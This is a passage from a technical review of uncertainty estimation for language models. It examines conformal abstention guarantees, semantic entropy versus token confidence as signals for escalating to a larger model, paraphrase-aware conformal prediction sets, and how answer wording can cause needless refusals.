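The paper's abstract claims a limit on the error rate among accepted answers, but the theorem only guarantees that the method accepts at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of correct answers, which limits needless refusals. The method sets its cut-off using only the held-out questions that the model answered correctly. If a model is right on 600 of 1,000 questions and $\alpha$ is 0.10, the system should accept about 540 of the right answers, but the theorem sets no limit on how many of the 400 wrong ones it accepts. With a random score, it would accept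 about 360 of them, so 40% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

Karimi and colleagues do measure the error rate among accepted answers, and it stays below $\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | Correct answers accepted | All questions accepted | Errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.1% | 55.4% | 4.4% |
| 0.10 | 92.3% | 75.8% | 8.8% |
| 0.20 | 83.5% | 89.4% | 17.8% |

These figures cannot all be right if they describe the same questions and the published rule. A cut-off that accepts more of the correct answers must accept at least as many questions overall, but in this table the share of questions accepted falls as the share of correct answers accepted rises. The rows also imply different accuracies for the model across all questions, about 55% in the first row and 88% in the last. The method may still rank answers well, but this table is poor evidence of how many questions a system using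 it could answer at a given error rate.

The correctness labels may also be unreliable, because the study counts an answer as correct if its embedding is similar enough to the reference answer's. Hoche and colleagues found that general-purpose embeddings can be highly similar for contradictory sentences.

### Passing hard questions to a larger model

Instead of declining to answer, a system can *escalate* a question to a larger and more expensive model. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested whether semantic entropy indicates the need to escalate better than *token confidence*, the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer. They also scored each question by its difficulty alone, a control that earlier studies of escalation had apparently left out.

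On GSM8K, the set of school word problems, the smaller model was Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the larger had 12 billion parameters. The smaller model answered each of 250 questions ten times. A second test, run twice, used 96 invented arithmetic problems and a similar pair of models. The table shows each score's AUROC for detecting the smaller model's mistakes.

| Score | GSM8K | Invented arithmetic, first run | Invented arithmetic, second run |
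|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.871 | 0.830 | 0.867 |
| Token confidence | 0.647 | 0.431 | 0.433 |
| Difficulty | 0.649 | 0.839 | 0.830 |

Semantic entropy beat token confidence on both tests. But on the invented problems, it did no better than a count of the digits and operations in the question, which requires no model. On GSM8K, it clearly beat a measure of difficulty, even though that measure used the number of steps in the reference solution, which a real system would not have. A second sample of 150 GSM8K questions gave almost the same result, with an AUROC of 0.863 for semantic entropy.

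This is good evidence that agreement among samples provides information that token confidence doesn't, at least on word problems. But it is weak evidence about paraphrase, because a program extracted the final answer from each response before grouping, and the answers on these tests are numbers, which have few possible wordings. Token confidence was averaged over the model's written working, so the comparison is between agreement on a result and the predictability of the text leading to it.

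Semantic entropy also had a smaller advantage at predicting whether escalation would help, which happens only when the larger model succeeds where the smaller one fails. Its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.734, compared with 0.648 for token confidence, and the margins of error overlapped. When Pishehvar and colleagues used only three samples, token confidence did slightly better, at 0.658 to 0.630.

Repeated sampling can use more resources than it saves. If an answer from the smaller model counts as one unit and an answer from the larger model counts as 12, taking ten samples and escalating 56% of the questions uses 16.7 units per question. Sending every question to the larger model uses 12. With five samples, the system used 11.6 units and was 52.0% accurate, compared with 48.4% for always using the larger model. A system that only abstains also needs the extra samples. Karimi and colleagues measured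 5.47 seconds per question for their method and 0.86 for a single answer.

Agreement also seems to lose its advantage on short factual answers. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) used agreement in meaning among several small models to decide when to call a larger one. According to Pishehvar and colleagues, the paper found that token confidence did better than agreement on short questions answered from memory. This resembles the TriviaQA result at the 10% limit and fits the idea that string-based scores are distorted less when an answer has few wordings. The small models' low accuracy on those questions may also explain the finding.

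### Larger answer sets and reworded questions

When uncertain, a conformal system can also return a set of several answers instead of abstaining. It guarantees that the set contains the right answer a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. A poor confidence score makes the sets larger.

*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) shows this drawback in tests of Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions with six options each. When the model had to choose the right reply in a dialogue, prediction sets based on its own option probabilities contained the right answer 90.9% of the time and had an average of 3.38 options. The paper's method reached 92.7% with an average of only 1.55 options. The 90.9% figure alone would not show that the first sets included, on average, more than half of the options.

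The method rewords the question several times and averages the scores for each option. Despite its name, it does not deal with paraphrased answers. The options are fixed labels, so an answer's probability is not split across different wordings.

Most of the improvement came from a small classifier, trained on the model's internal activations to predict the right option, rather than from paraphrasing. In tests with reworded questions, this classifier alone reduced the average set from 2.89 options to 1.37 across five datasets. When the classifier was also trained on paraphrases, averaging over six versions of the question reduced the average set only from 1.36 options to 1.33. Averaging did lead to about 16% fewer changes in the sets when a question was reworded.

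Conformal guarantees assume that new questions resemble the held-out ones, and rewording only the new questions can break this assumption. In the study, this rewording reduced one comparison method's coverage on MMLU from 90.4% to 84.8%, even though the method averaged the model's probabilities over paraphrases. A change in how a model words its *answers* could similarly make a threshold on string probability less reliable. If an operator sets the threshold while the model replies with bare dates, and a new prompt then makes it write full sentences, the same knowledge will produce lower scores and more refusals.

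### Refusals by number of wordings

None of these studies reports how a system's abstention rate varies with the number of ways to word its answer, and no other published study seems to either. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022), for example, compares which questions about images two systems choose to answer, but sorts them by difficulty rather than by how many wordings the answer has.

Comparing long and short answers tests this only roughly, because long answers also tend to involve harder questions and more reasoning. A better test could sample 50 answers per question and group them by meaning. Researchers could then compare questions whose largest groups are about the same size, so the model is about equally confident in each, but whose largest groups contain different numbers of distinct wordings. If splitting probability across paraphrases causes needless refusals, a threshold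 on string probability should reject more of the answers with many wordings than of those with few, even when both are right equally often.
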